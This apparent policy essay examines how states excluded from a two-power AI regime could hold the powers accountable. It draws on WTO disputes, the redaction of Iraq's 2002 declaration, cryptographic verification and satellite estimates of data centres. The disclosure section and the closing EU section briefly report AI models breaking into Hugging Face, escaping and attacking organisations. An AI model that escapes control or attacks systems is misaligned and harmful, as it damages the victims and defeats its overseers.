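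In 1997 the WTO ruled against European import rules that favoured bananas from former colonies over Latin American ones. In 2000 Ecuador became the first country allowed to cross-retaliate, but it never did. The United States, which had joined the complaint on behalf of American fruit companies, had already put heavy tariffs on $191.4 million of European goods. Europe agreed in 2001 to change its system, and after eight more years of argument over the details, it agreed to cut its tariff from €176 a tonne to €114 by 2017. This was a real improvement for Ecuador, but it took two decades and the support of the United States.

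Brazil did better because it could threaten retaliation on its own. In 2002 it complained about American subsidies that encouraged farmers to grow more cotton, pushing down the world price. It won in 2005, and the United States repealed one programme but kept most of the others. In 2009 the arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate under a formula that came to about $829 million for the following year, partly by suspending protection of American intellectual property.

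In March 2010 Brazil published a list of American goods, from cars to cosmetics, that would face higher tariffs from April 7. It also began consulting on which patents and copyrights to suspend. These threats gave American exporters and drug companies a strong interest in the cotton dispute. Days before the deadline, the United States offered to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. It stopped paying in 2013, and in 2014 it gave a final $300 million in return for Brazil's promise not to retaliate.

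The settlement money suited both governments. Congress didn't have to take subsidies away from American farmers in the middle of a farm bill, and Brazil avoided making its own imports more expensive. But American taxpayers were now funding Brazilian growers so that the American subsidies could continue. Benin and Chad, whose much poorer farmers suffered from the same low prices, had supported Brazil's case, but they had no comparable threat to make and received no such settlement from the United States.

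The United States also gave way in the shrimp case, where four developing countries won better treatment without retaliating. It could satisfy that ruling by changing its guidelines, whereas the gambling and cotton rulings required Congress to change laws that powerful groups wanted to keep. The difficulty of complying probably matters as much as the winner's strength.

### Appeals into the void

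Even Brazil might not get its cotton money today. Under WTO rules, a first-instance panel's ruling doesn't become binding while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body hasn't had enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. A losing country can therefore stop a case by appealing to a body that has no judges. Governments had done this with 32 rulings by April 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*.

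The United States argues that the judges exceeded their powers. RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* includes the cotton ruling among those the United States objected to. American complaints were mostly about other matters, such as how to calculate duties on unfairly cheap imports. But the court collapsed partly because it was willing to rule against the United States, which should worry anyone designing a court for AI.

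On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that it was the 102nd such proposal and that the United States rejected it again. At the same meeting, Brazil requested a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent. The United States objected, but this only delays the panel, because a second request creates it automatically. If Brazil wins, however, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

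The United States did this earlier in the year, in a case China brought against American tax credits that gave clean-energy projects a bonus for using American steel and components. Naidu (2026) explains in *Into the Void* that the United States didn't dispute that the credits broke trade rules. It argued only that they protected public morals, lost on January 30, and appealed less than a month later. China is a great power with plenty of ways to retaliate, so the breakdown hurts it less than it would hurt a country like Ecuador.

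Other countries also appeal to the Appellate Body while it can't hear cases. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the European Union and Indonesia both appealed parts of a ruling on steel duties in November 2025. The EU says it repeatedly asked Indonesia to join a substitute system in which members agree to send appeals to arbitrators. In *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, Stratos Pahis counted 26 members of that system at the end of 2023, including China and the EU but not the United States. The system works well enough among countries that want it to, but it can't bind a great power that stays out.

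Negotiations on repairing the whole system have stalled. Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) finds only one reported area of convergence, on easier access to dispute settlement for developing countries, and no progress there since December 2024. Governments still litigate, however, and started 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). A panel ruling can still embarrass the loser or strengthen the winner's position in talks.

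Great powers can also invoke national security to resist WTO cases. USTR's *United States* (2025), a filing in the tax-credit case, restates the American view that each country judges its own security needs. In December 2022, WTO panels had rejected this argument when the United States used it to defend tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States appealed those rulings to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear cases. The same month, China complained to the WTO about American controls on advanced chips. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security, and by 2025 the case still hadn't reached a panel.

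Naidu warns that if each country could judge its own security claims, only geopolitically powerful countries would benefit. Ghana could invoke the security exception too, but a larger trading partner could punish it for doing so.

### Building a court into an AI agreement

An AI agreement would need to secure consent to a tribunal's jurisdiction before anyone had a grievance. The United States and China could give that consent in the treaty itself and name the excluded states as possible claimants, since a court created by two states would normally hear cases only from those two. Britain and the United States both narrowed their consent to jurisdiction when a case went badly or looked likely to. The treaty could therefore delay any withdrawal by two years and preserve claims already filed. It could also count a written complaint left unanswered for ninety days as a dispute, so that a claim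 would not be dismissed for lack of one, as the Marshall Islands' was.

No single member should be able to shut the tribunal down. Judges could stay in office until their successors took over, and a first ruling could become final if nobody heard the appeal within six months.

The remedy shouldn't depend on the winner's strength. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting countries sell their right to retaliate, which would have allowed Antigua to sell its $21 million in retaliation rights to a larger country. But the buyer would have had to risk a quarrel with Washington, and the WTO never adopted the idea. A deposit might work better. Each AI power could place, say, $2 billion with a neutral bank. If Kenya proved that one of them had cut off its hospitals' access to a promised model and won $40 million, the bank would pay Kenya directly, whether or not it could retaliate. The power would then have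 to top up the deposit or lose its right to inspect its rival's data centres, which it would value far more than the money.

Awarding only money would have the same weakness as the cotton settlement, because two governments that expected trillions of dollars from frontier AI might pay every award and continue the breach. The tribunal would therefore also need to order them to stop, and to increase the award each month until they did.

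The security exception would be the hardest clause to negotiate. Excluded states would want a short list of circumstances that justified breaking a promise, such as a credible report that a buyer was passing chips to a weapons programme. Judges with security clearance could examine the evidence in private and decide whether the exception applied. Washington and Beijing might well insist on deciding that themselves. The excluded states' best fallback would then be a rule that a power invoking security must compensate innocent buyers for any harm, even if it keeps its evidence secret.

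## Whether disclosure would spread dangerous AI capabilities

Excluded states need information to object, sue or bargain effectively. But some of the facts that would show whether a privileged state is keeping its promises could also help others build what the regime restricts. The Security Council faced this problem in December 2002, when Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members received the full text, while the ten elected members received an edited version.

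### What the elected members couldn't read

On Friday, December 6, the Council had first agreed on a more equal procedure, in which UN weapons inspectors and the IAEA would screen the declaration for dangerous material before any government saw it, according to the United Nations' *December 6 Press Statement by Security Council President* (2002). Preston (2002) reported in *US Is First to Get a Copy of* that senior American officials decided that evening not to wait the seven to ten days the screening would take. Secretary of State Colin Powell called the government of Colombia, which held the Council's presidency. He had just announced a large increase in American military aid there. Colombia then asked the inspectors to give the United States a full copy, and American officials duplicated it for the other four permanent members. A Colombian diplomat called this a "political decision".

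According to a UN release in Scoop's *UNSC decides to release Iraqi declaration to some* (2002), the official reason for giving Iraq's declaration to only some Security Council members was that they had the expertise to judge what was dangerous. American officials added that the five permanent members already knew how to build nuclear weapons and so had nothing to learn from it.

The inspectors made the cuts, but UN News' *Chief UN arms inspector predicts initial analysis of Iraqi declaration ready* (2002) reports that they first asked the permanent members for advice. The five permanent members could therefore influence what the ten elected members would read. The IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"* lists what the agency removed from the nuclear part: details of weapons technology, Iraq's attempts to develop it, and anything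 that could serve as a "shopping list" for equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful* reports that the inspectors also removed the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq.

Dawn reported that the elected members received about 3,500 pages on December 17. Much of the missing material was probably supporting papers, since the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, had put the main part of the document at about 3,000 pages. Syria sent its copy back the next day, and its deputy ambassador called the arrangement "unacceptable discrimination". Most of the other elected members had accepted the arrangement, some very reluctantly.

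There was a good case for cutting the weapons instructions. In 2006 the US government posted captured Iraqi documents on a public website, including nuclear papers that European diplomats said matched unedited parts of the 2002 declaration. IAEA officials protested that the papers could help a country such as Iran, and the government closed the site. The Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* replied that the basics of bomb-building had long been public. But details of what Iraqi engineers had tried could save time for a state with its own programme. Syria may have been one, since the IAEA concluded in 2011 that a building Israel had bombed there in 2007 was very likely a secret reactor.

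The reason for cutting the supplier names was weaker. Blix said that if inspectors named suppliers publicly, no other supplier would talk to them. His predecessor had kept such names secret in the 1990s for the same reason. But the names also embarrassed several permanent members. Within days a German newspaper obtained the list, which included 80 German and 24 American companies, according to The Independent's *Leaked report says German and US firms supplied arms to Saddam*. Blix's argument against publishing the names doesn't explain why diplomats from Ireland or Singapore couldn't have read them in confidence.

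The timing may have done more harm than the cuts. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, Blix (2002) told the Council on December 19 that some members had had the text for only one day. The permanent members had had it for more than a week. The same day, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, declared that omissions in the document were "another material breach" of Iraq's obligations, a finding that could help justify a war. UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002) reports that Syria's ambassador attended the closed meeting but didn't take part, because he couldn't evaluate a text he hadn't seen in full.

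### Sorting AI information

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Iraq's weapons recipes were a serious hazard but were little help in judging whether Iraq had disarmed since 1998. Information about AI also varies widely in how dangerous it is and how much it helps outsiders judge a privileged state.

| Information | Value for accountability | Hazard if published |
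|---|---|---|
| Total computing power used in training | High, if the agreement limits it | Low, though it gives rivals a target |
| Deployment decisions (who may use a model, and why) | High | Low |
| Safety-test results | High | Low for scores, high for dangerous questions and answers |
| Incident reports | High | Low for what happened, high for how to repeat it |
| Training methods | Fairly low, except to show that a smaller run can now match a larger one | High |
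| Attack details, such as unrepaired software flaws | Low | Very high until the repair |
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Very low | Very high and permanent |

The conflict between disclosure and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities is therefore limited. Privileged states can fairly safely publish their computing totals and deployment decisions, from which outsiders could judge a great deal. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from model weights, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that current techniques can't reliably verify a model's inner workings.

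Safety tests and incidents are harder to disclose safely because the same report may contain both useful and dangerous facts. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Kenya's government needed to know the date, the damage and whether the company had regained control, but not the sequence of commands that would let someone repeat the break-in.

Disclosing even the safer items carries some risk. Every government learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work, and a rival might similarly learn from a startling test score which line of research to pursue. The board also warns that a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategic secrets. A privileged state might reasonably publish its total national capacity but withhold the locations of its data centres.

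### Ways to reveal less

Suppose an agreement caps the computing power in each training run, and Kenya wants to know whether an American company stayed under the cap. Kenya could find out in several ways that would protect most of the company's secrets.

Managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows in challenge inspections, might work like this in a data centre:

1. The inspectors say what they need to establish, such as how many chips the building holds.
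2. The company covers screens and logs off computers that display unrelated secrets.
3. The inspectors choose a few rooms at random, so the company can't prepare only those rooms.
4. If the company refuses to show something, it offers another way to answer the question.
5. The inspectors report anything they couldn't establish.

The convention already provides for covered displays, random selection and alternative evidence, and AI inspectors could use the same methods today.

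With aggregated reporting, each company sends its figures to a common office, which checks them, adds them up and publishes only the total. Statistical agencies do this routinely. But when there are few companies, the total can reveal individual figures. If two companies used 9 million chip-hours between them, the one that used 4 million can work out that its rival used 5 million. The office could publish a range instead, or say only whether each company stayed under the cap.

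Delayed release suits secrets that stop being dangerous after a time. The company deposits the full report with a neutral office and publishes a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from the file. An altered file would produce a different string. On an agreed date, or once engineers repair the flaw it describes, the office releases the report and readers check it against the fingerprint. Security researchers already delay publication, often giving a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw. But the release can come too late for the decision that the information was supposed to inform.

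Another possibility is to clear inspectors from excluded states. These states could jointly nominate ten specialists, and each AI power could reject a few. The rest would pass security checks, read the full file in a guarded room, leave their notes behind and tell their governments only whether the published summary was accurate. This has some precedent, since citizens of countries without nuclear weapons ran both offices that edited Iraq's declaration. Blix was Swedish, and the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, was Egyptian. Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested the safeguards on an American frontier model before its release. No agreement yet gives excluded states a right to this kind of access. An inspector might also leak or spy. American intelligence used an earlier UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

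With a trusted third party, inspectors might not need to see the secrets. The UN board suggests a neutral data centre, still only a proposal, that the parties would build and guard together. The company would load its model, the examiners would load their test, and both sides would approve the program that ran it. Only the score would leave the building. Scher and Thiergart point out that the examiners must also confirm that they have the right model, for example by matching its weights to those of the version the company uses. Some chips can already run such private tests through a feature called confidential computing, but the board doubts that this feature would withstand every government's attempts to break it.

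Cryptographic proofs could reveal even less. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind man shows a friend a red ball and a green one. He puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he knows that the balls differ, but not which one is red.

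For a training cap, the proof would involve these steps:

1. The company keeps a log, *L*, of the computing power it used and publishes the log's fingerprint, *H(L)*.
2. The parties agree on a program that adds up the total, *C(L)*.
3. The company produces a proof that it has a log with that fingerprint and that *C(L)* is no greater than the cap.
4. Kenya checks the proof on an ordinary computer and learns only that the statement is true.

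Existing cryptography can easily prove a sum like this. But a company could leave a secret training run out of the log and the proof would still be valid, so inspectors would have to count the chips and check that the log covered all of them. Researchers have proved every step of training for small models, but doing so for a frontier model would probably cost far more than the training itself. Secure processors might be cheaper, but they are also still at the research stage.

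### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent example of a developer restricting a dangerous AI capability to chosen users is Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic argued that similar capabilities would soon spread to people who might use them harmfully, and that defenders needed a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access.

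The danger was real, as the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws after a month. Anthropic published the total and some examples but promised fuller details only after the repairs were widely in place, which combined aggregated reporting with delayed release. On June 2, after discussions with the US government and others, the company announced about 150 more places (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against misuse (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026).

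On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the newer, restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for all customers. The government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

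*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early users, including the American company Cisco, kept the older preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off. On June 26 the US government let some American companies use Mythos again, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). It had lifted the controls by July 1, but *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the government still hadn't told Anthropic why it had imposed them.

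The European Union responded by negotiating for access and trying to strengthen its own defences. In July it proposed a cybersecurity plan, which Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) discusses in the context of Europe's reliance on American AI. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by September 10, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was three months after the American order and more than two months after the controls had ended. The EU has a huge market and a law that lets it demand information from AI companies. A country with less leverage, such as Kenya, could expect to wait longer.

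Excluded countries benefited somewhat. Kenya's government uses software from Microsoft and other partners, so repairs to that software protect Kenya too. But nobody outside the programme could use the model to search for flaws in a tax system that Kenyan programmers had written. A commentary in UN Today objected that a private company had chosen who got access without any international oversight.

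### When secrecy is a pretext

Critics of secrecy often suspect that governments cite danger to hide embarrassment or protect an advantage. One way to test this is to compare what a government hides with what is dangerous. Withholding Iraq's weapons recipes passes the test because the recipes were dangerous. Withholding the supplier names mostly fails it, although Blix had an honest reason to keep them out of the newspapers. A pretext is hard to prove because honest and self-serving reasons can support the same redaction.

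Selective disclosure is easier to defend when the people allowed to see the secret pose less risk than those who aren't. The five nuclear powers couldn't learn much from Iraq's bomb designs, so giving them the text added little danger. The June order on Fable and Mythos is harder to defend. An American criminal could exploit a hole in the safeguards as easily as a foreign one, and the excluded foreign nationals included allied officials whose job was to repair software. The government's defenders can reply that export law, which distinguishes people by nationality, was the tool it had for acting quickly.

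The government's silence after it lifted the controls is more suspicious, because it could have described the type of problem and the evidence that someone had solved it without explaining how to get around the safeguards. The silence doesn't prove a hidden motive, since officials may have seen no advantage in explaining themselves. But excluded states suffer the same harm either way, because they can't tell a justified shutdown from an arbitrary one.

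Anthropic's own restrictions look less like a pretext. The ten thousand flaws support its account of the danger, and it gave up sales by keeping the model from most customers. But the restrictions also gave several of the world's largest companies an early advantage. If Anthropic published its criteria for choosing partners and its reasons for refusing applicants, outsiders could judge whether the selection was fair without learning how to attack a computer.

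### Who should decide on redactions

The privileged states shouldn't have the final word on cuts to evidence about themselves. An AI agreement could give that job to a panel of five cleared specialists, one from each of the two AI powers and three whom the excluded states choose. The procedure might be as follows:

1. A power marks the passages it wants to withhold and gives a reason from a short list, such as an unrepaired flaw or a method for building a restricted model. Embarrassment isn't on the list.
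2. The panel reads the full text and accepts, narrows or rejects each cut within fourteen days.
3. Every government receives the resulting text on the same day. Except in an emergency, nobody may use it to accuse a state of a breach for another ten days.
4. An excluded state may appeal within thirty days to three cleared judges who took no part in the first decision. A special advocate with security clearance argues its case.
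5. Each cut expires after a year unless the panel renews it.

Outside review can lead to more disclosure even when governments control the review. In the United States, a panel of officials from several agencies hears appeals over documents that one agency wants to keep secret, and it has released at least part of most documents it has reviewed.

Washington and Beijing wouldn't let a panel of three outsiders publish their secrets by majority vote. The panel could instead declare that a power had withheld a passage without good reason, and the other parties could then presume that the passage would have revealed a breach. Courts in many countries treat litigants who hide evidence similarly. The power would keep its secret but could no longer use the missing passage to claim that it had complied.

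The two powers might still undermine the panel by refusing security clearance to every capable nominee. The agreement could limit each power to three refusals a year and let the excluded states fill any remaining vacancy from a list of specialists both powers have cleared in advance.

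## Whether outsiders can check the AI powers by their own means

Outsiders do not need permission from Washington or Beijing to buy satellite images, read building permits or grade companies on what they publish. Those with a large enough market can also require a company to answer questions before it sells its models there. Excluded states may never get the inspectors, courts and panels they want, because the privileged states would have to agree to them.

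Buchanan and Keohane expected scattered outside experts to make officials more careful. Such experts have watched the nuclear powers for decades, long enough to show how much they can find out and whether their scrutiny changes how governments behave.

### Counting American warheads

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington, estimates the size of every country's nuclear arsenal from sources such as budgets, treaty data and officials' remarks. The Federation of American Scientists' *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced* describes how its analysts Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris used one such remark:

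1. Donald Cook, a senior official in the American weapons programme, said publicly that the stockpile had shrunk by 87 percent from its peak.
2. The government had already declassified the peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967, so his remark implied that 4,063 were left.
3. Kristensen and Norris had estimated 4,650, so Kristensen asked Cook whether he had meant 87 percent.
4. Cook said he had made a mistake and the right figure was about 85 percent, which implied roughly 4,688.

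The US government later put its nuclear stockpile at 4,804 weapons. Kristensen's *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified* compares that figure with the earlier estimate. *Size of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Remains Classified* and *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*, both from the Federation of American Scientists, allow the same comparison for two other years.

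| Date of official figure | FAS estimate | Official figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | 5,200 | 5,113 | 2% too high |
| September 2013 | 4,650 | 4,804 | 3% too low |
| September 2020 | 3,800 | 3,750 | 1% too high |

These estimates of a secret number are remarkably good, but the United States is the easiest nuclear power to study because it publishes detailed budgets and its officials sometimes answer questions. Russia and China publish no totals, so nobody can check the estimates for them in the same way. Schneider (2024), in *The 2024 Edition of the Federation of American Scientists Report*, complains that the federation gave no source for the American intelligence assessments it cited on a Russian submarine missile. The complaint is reasonable, because readers can't check an estimate without knowing where its inputs came from.

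Accurate estimates didn't force the American government to be open either. The first Trump administration withheld the official figure for three years, although anyone could read a close estimate online.

### China's missile silos

In June 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, identified about 119 missile silos under construction near Yumen in western China, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. A few weeks later Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists used commercial satellite images to find another field near Hami, 380 kilometres away.

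The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* explains how the group identified the field from satellite images. Sharper images from Planet, an American satellite company, showed domes over 14 construction sites and cleared soil at 19 more. The sites were about three kilometres apart in an almost perfect grid, whose outline had room for about 110 silos. The domes also matched those at Yumen and at a training area where China had already built silos. In August, an institute of the US Air Force disclosed a third field. Before these three fields, China had about 20 silos for intercontinental missiles.

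China announced nothing, and some people suggested that the sites were for windmills. But American officials appeared to confirm the discoveries, and the Pentagon later reported that China had completed at least 300 silos in the three fields. The researchers were right about the construction, but they couldn't see what China would put in the silos. FAS calculated that China's intercontinental missiles might eventually carry about 415 warheads if each new silo held a single-warhead missile, or more than 875 if each missile carried three. China might also leave some silos empty.

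Kristensen and Korda (2021) note that American officials had said for several years that China would at least double its arsenal, but had given the public no supporting details. Other countries could now judge the claim for themselves. The State Department called on Beijing to discuss ways of reducing nuclear risks, and Defense News' *US military warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* reports that American commanders cited the silos as a sign of a growing threat. Exposure gave everyone better information, but it did not lead China to explain the silos, limit its missiles or stop building.

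### Estimating a data centre from its cooling

Epoch AI, a research group, uses similar methods to track AI data centres. Satellites can't see the chips inside a building, but AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites need rows of fans and cooling towers outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the main steps:

1. Analysts find a site through news reports, company announcements or satellite images.
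2. They look for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.
3. They count the cooling units and measure the fans, then use specifications for hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units can remove.
4. They divide the total by a "cooling overhead", because some of the heat comes from lights and power supplies. This gives the power available for computing.
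5. If they don't know which chips the site uses, they infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time. They then divide the power by what each chip and its supporting equipment consume.

Outsiders can use permits to check on American data centres. Data centres have diesel generators for power cuts, and American companies normally need an air-quality permit to install them. These permits often state how much power the generators can supply, and some include blueprints.

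Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

Some estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the electrical power available to a site's computers is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. It once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Its estimates of computing capacity are even less certain when it also has to infer which chips a site uses.

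### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes most of the calculation, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* supplies the rest.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. One zone has few cooling towers, so Epoch AI assumed that it held no powerful AI chips. It estimated that the cooling on four finished buildings elsewhere on the campus could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the four seemed to be running, because satellite images showed coloured smears from turning fans and, at one building, what looked like water vapour. After allowing for empty racks (about 76 percent of racks in the area were reportedly in use),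 Epoch AI estimated the power in use at 170 megawatts.

It then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips the company could have installed, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, so the site had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
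|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| Computing capacity, in H100 equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |

By these figures, Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, which is between 3 and 13 percent of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is right. The exact ratio is therefore quite uncertain, but Colossus 2 is much bigger across that range.

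Colossus 2 has nearly fourteen times Horinger's capacity but less than six times its power, so much of the gap in capacity comes from the type of chip, which satellite images don't show. If Horinger's chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the site would have about 200,000 H100 equivalents, or 18 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. That is unlikely at a Huawei flagship, but a government hiding smuggled chips could lead analysts to underestimate a site's capacity in this way.

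The comparison also covers only two sites. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and neither country depends on a single campus.

### What pictures can and can't prove

Suppose an agreement limited each training run to 10²⁷ operations. If Horinger's chips worked at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, or 9.6 × 10²⁶ at the top of Epoch AI's range. Outsiders could therefore be fairly confident that Horinger alone hadn't broken the limit in that time. Colossus 2 could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁷, enough to break the limit several times over, but pictures wouldn't show whether it had, because its fans turn the same way whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

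This method therefore clears small sites more easily than large ones, although outsiders are most worried about the large ones. It also misses several important things:

- Better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same computing power, with no change in the building.
- A company can use a powerful model internally without releasing it, so outsiders can't test it and may not know that it exists.
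- A developer can spread its work across many small sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent.
- Companies often rent computing power under secret contracts, so even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity may not show who uses it.

Photographs have changed a company's conduct at least once. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but an environmental group's aerial photographs showed 35 there in spring 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and an October satellite image showed 12.

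This worked because the law set a clear limit, anyone could count the turbines, and local authorities controlled the permits. Kenya could have bought a similar picture from a satellite company, but it had no power over the permits.

### Who controls the satellites

Satellite images are fairly cheap. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and the European Union provides less detailed ones for free. Under international practice, satellites may photograph a country without its consent.

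But many of the best commercial satellites belong to American companies such as Planet and Vantor, and American law lets the government impose national security restrictions on what they photograph or sell. In 2001 the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to one company's images of Afghanistan. In March 2025 the American government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that the United States had paid for, including some from Vantor, then called Maxar. An excluded state that relied on these companies to watch American data centres could lose access to their images when it most needed them.

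Other suppliers reduce the danger. Epoch AI also uses images from Airbus, a European company, and Chinese satellites photograph the United States. While the two AI powers remain rivals, each has a reason to expose the other's sites. But if they agreed to protect each other's secrets, European satellites would matter much more to everyone else.

Outsiders also know much more about American developers than about Chinese ones. Most of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. Epoch AI includes smaller foreign sites to balance its coverage, but it still depends on what Chinese authorities publish. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* reports that only one of the notable developers it studied, China's Zhipu AI, had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips, although DeepSeek and others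 reportedly use them too. A country that publishes more may therefore attract more criticism than one that behaves worse but publishes less.

### Grading the developers

Some outsiders use scorecards to try to judge conduct that satellite images can't show. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, asks independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In December 2025 they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek a D. Alibaba received a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems much more capable than today's.

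The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14.

The transparency index is some evidence that scorecards can change what companies disclose. Between October 2023 and May 2024 the average score rose from 37 to 58, and companies gave the researchers information they hadn't previously published. But the average fell to about 40 in 2025, probably in part because the researchers had made some of the questions harder and added companies that disclosed little. Even so, Meta dropped from 60 to 31, and whatever pressure the scores had created wasn't enough to stop it from becoming more secretive.

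Examples of companies changing a safety practice because of a bad grade are even harder to find. OpenAI's best-documented reversal came in May 2024, when it stopped threatening to take away departing employees' shares if they criticised the company. Former employees and a journalist had exposed the threat.

Both indexes mostly grade companies, whereas an AI treaty would bind governments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses how well 24 countries are prepared to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. But the assessment relies on public information, leaves out military AI and isn't meant to rank governments. Outsiders could use its questions to score the two AI powers, though mainly on what those powers chose to publish.

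### Europe's market as a check

The European Union would be an outsider in a two-power AI regime, but American companies want to sell to its 450 million people. The EU's AI Act therefore applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules in four main ways:

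- It can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
- It can require a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or remove it from the market.
- It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can ask about a model's inner workings and penalise a company that refuses to answer. That gives it far more power over AI companies than the UN's scientific panel has.

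The first big test of the EU's AI rules concerns the summer's escapes, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

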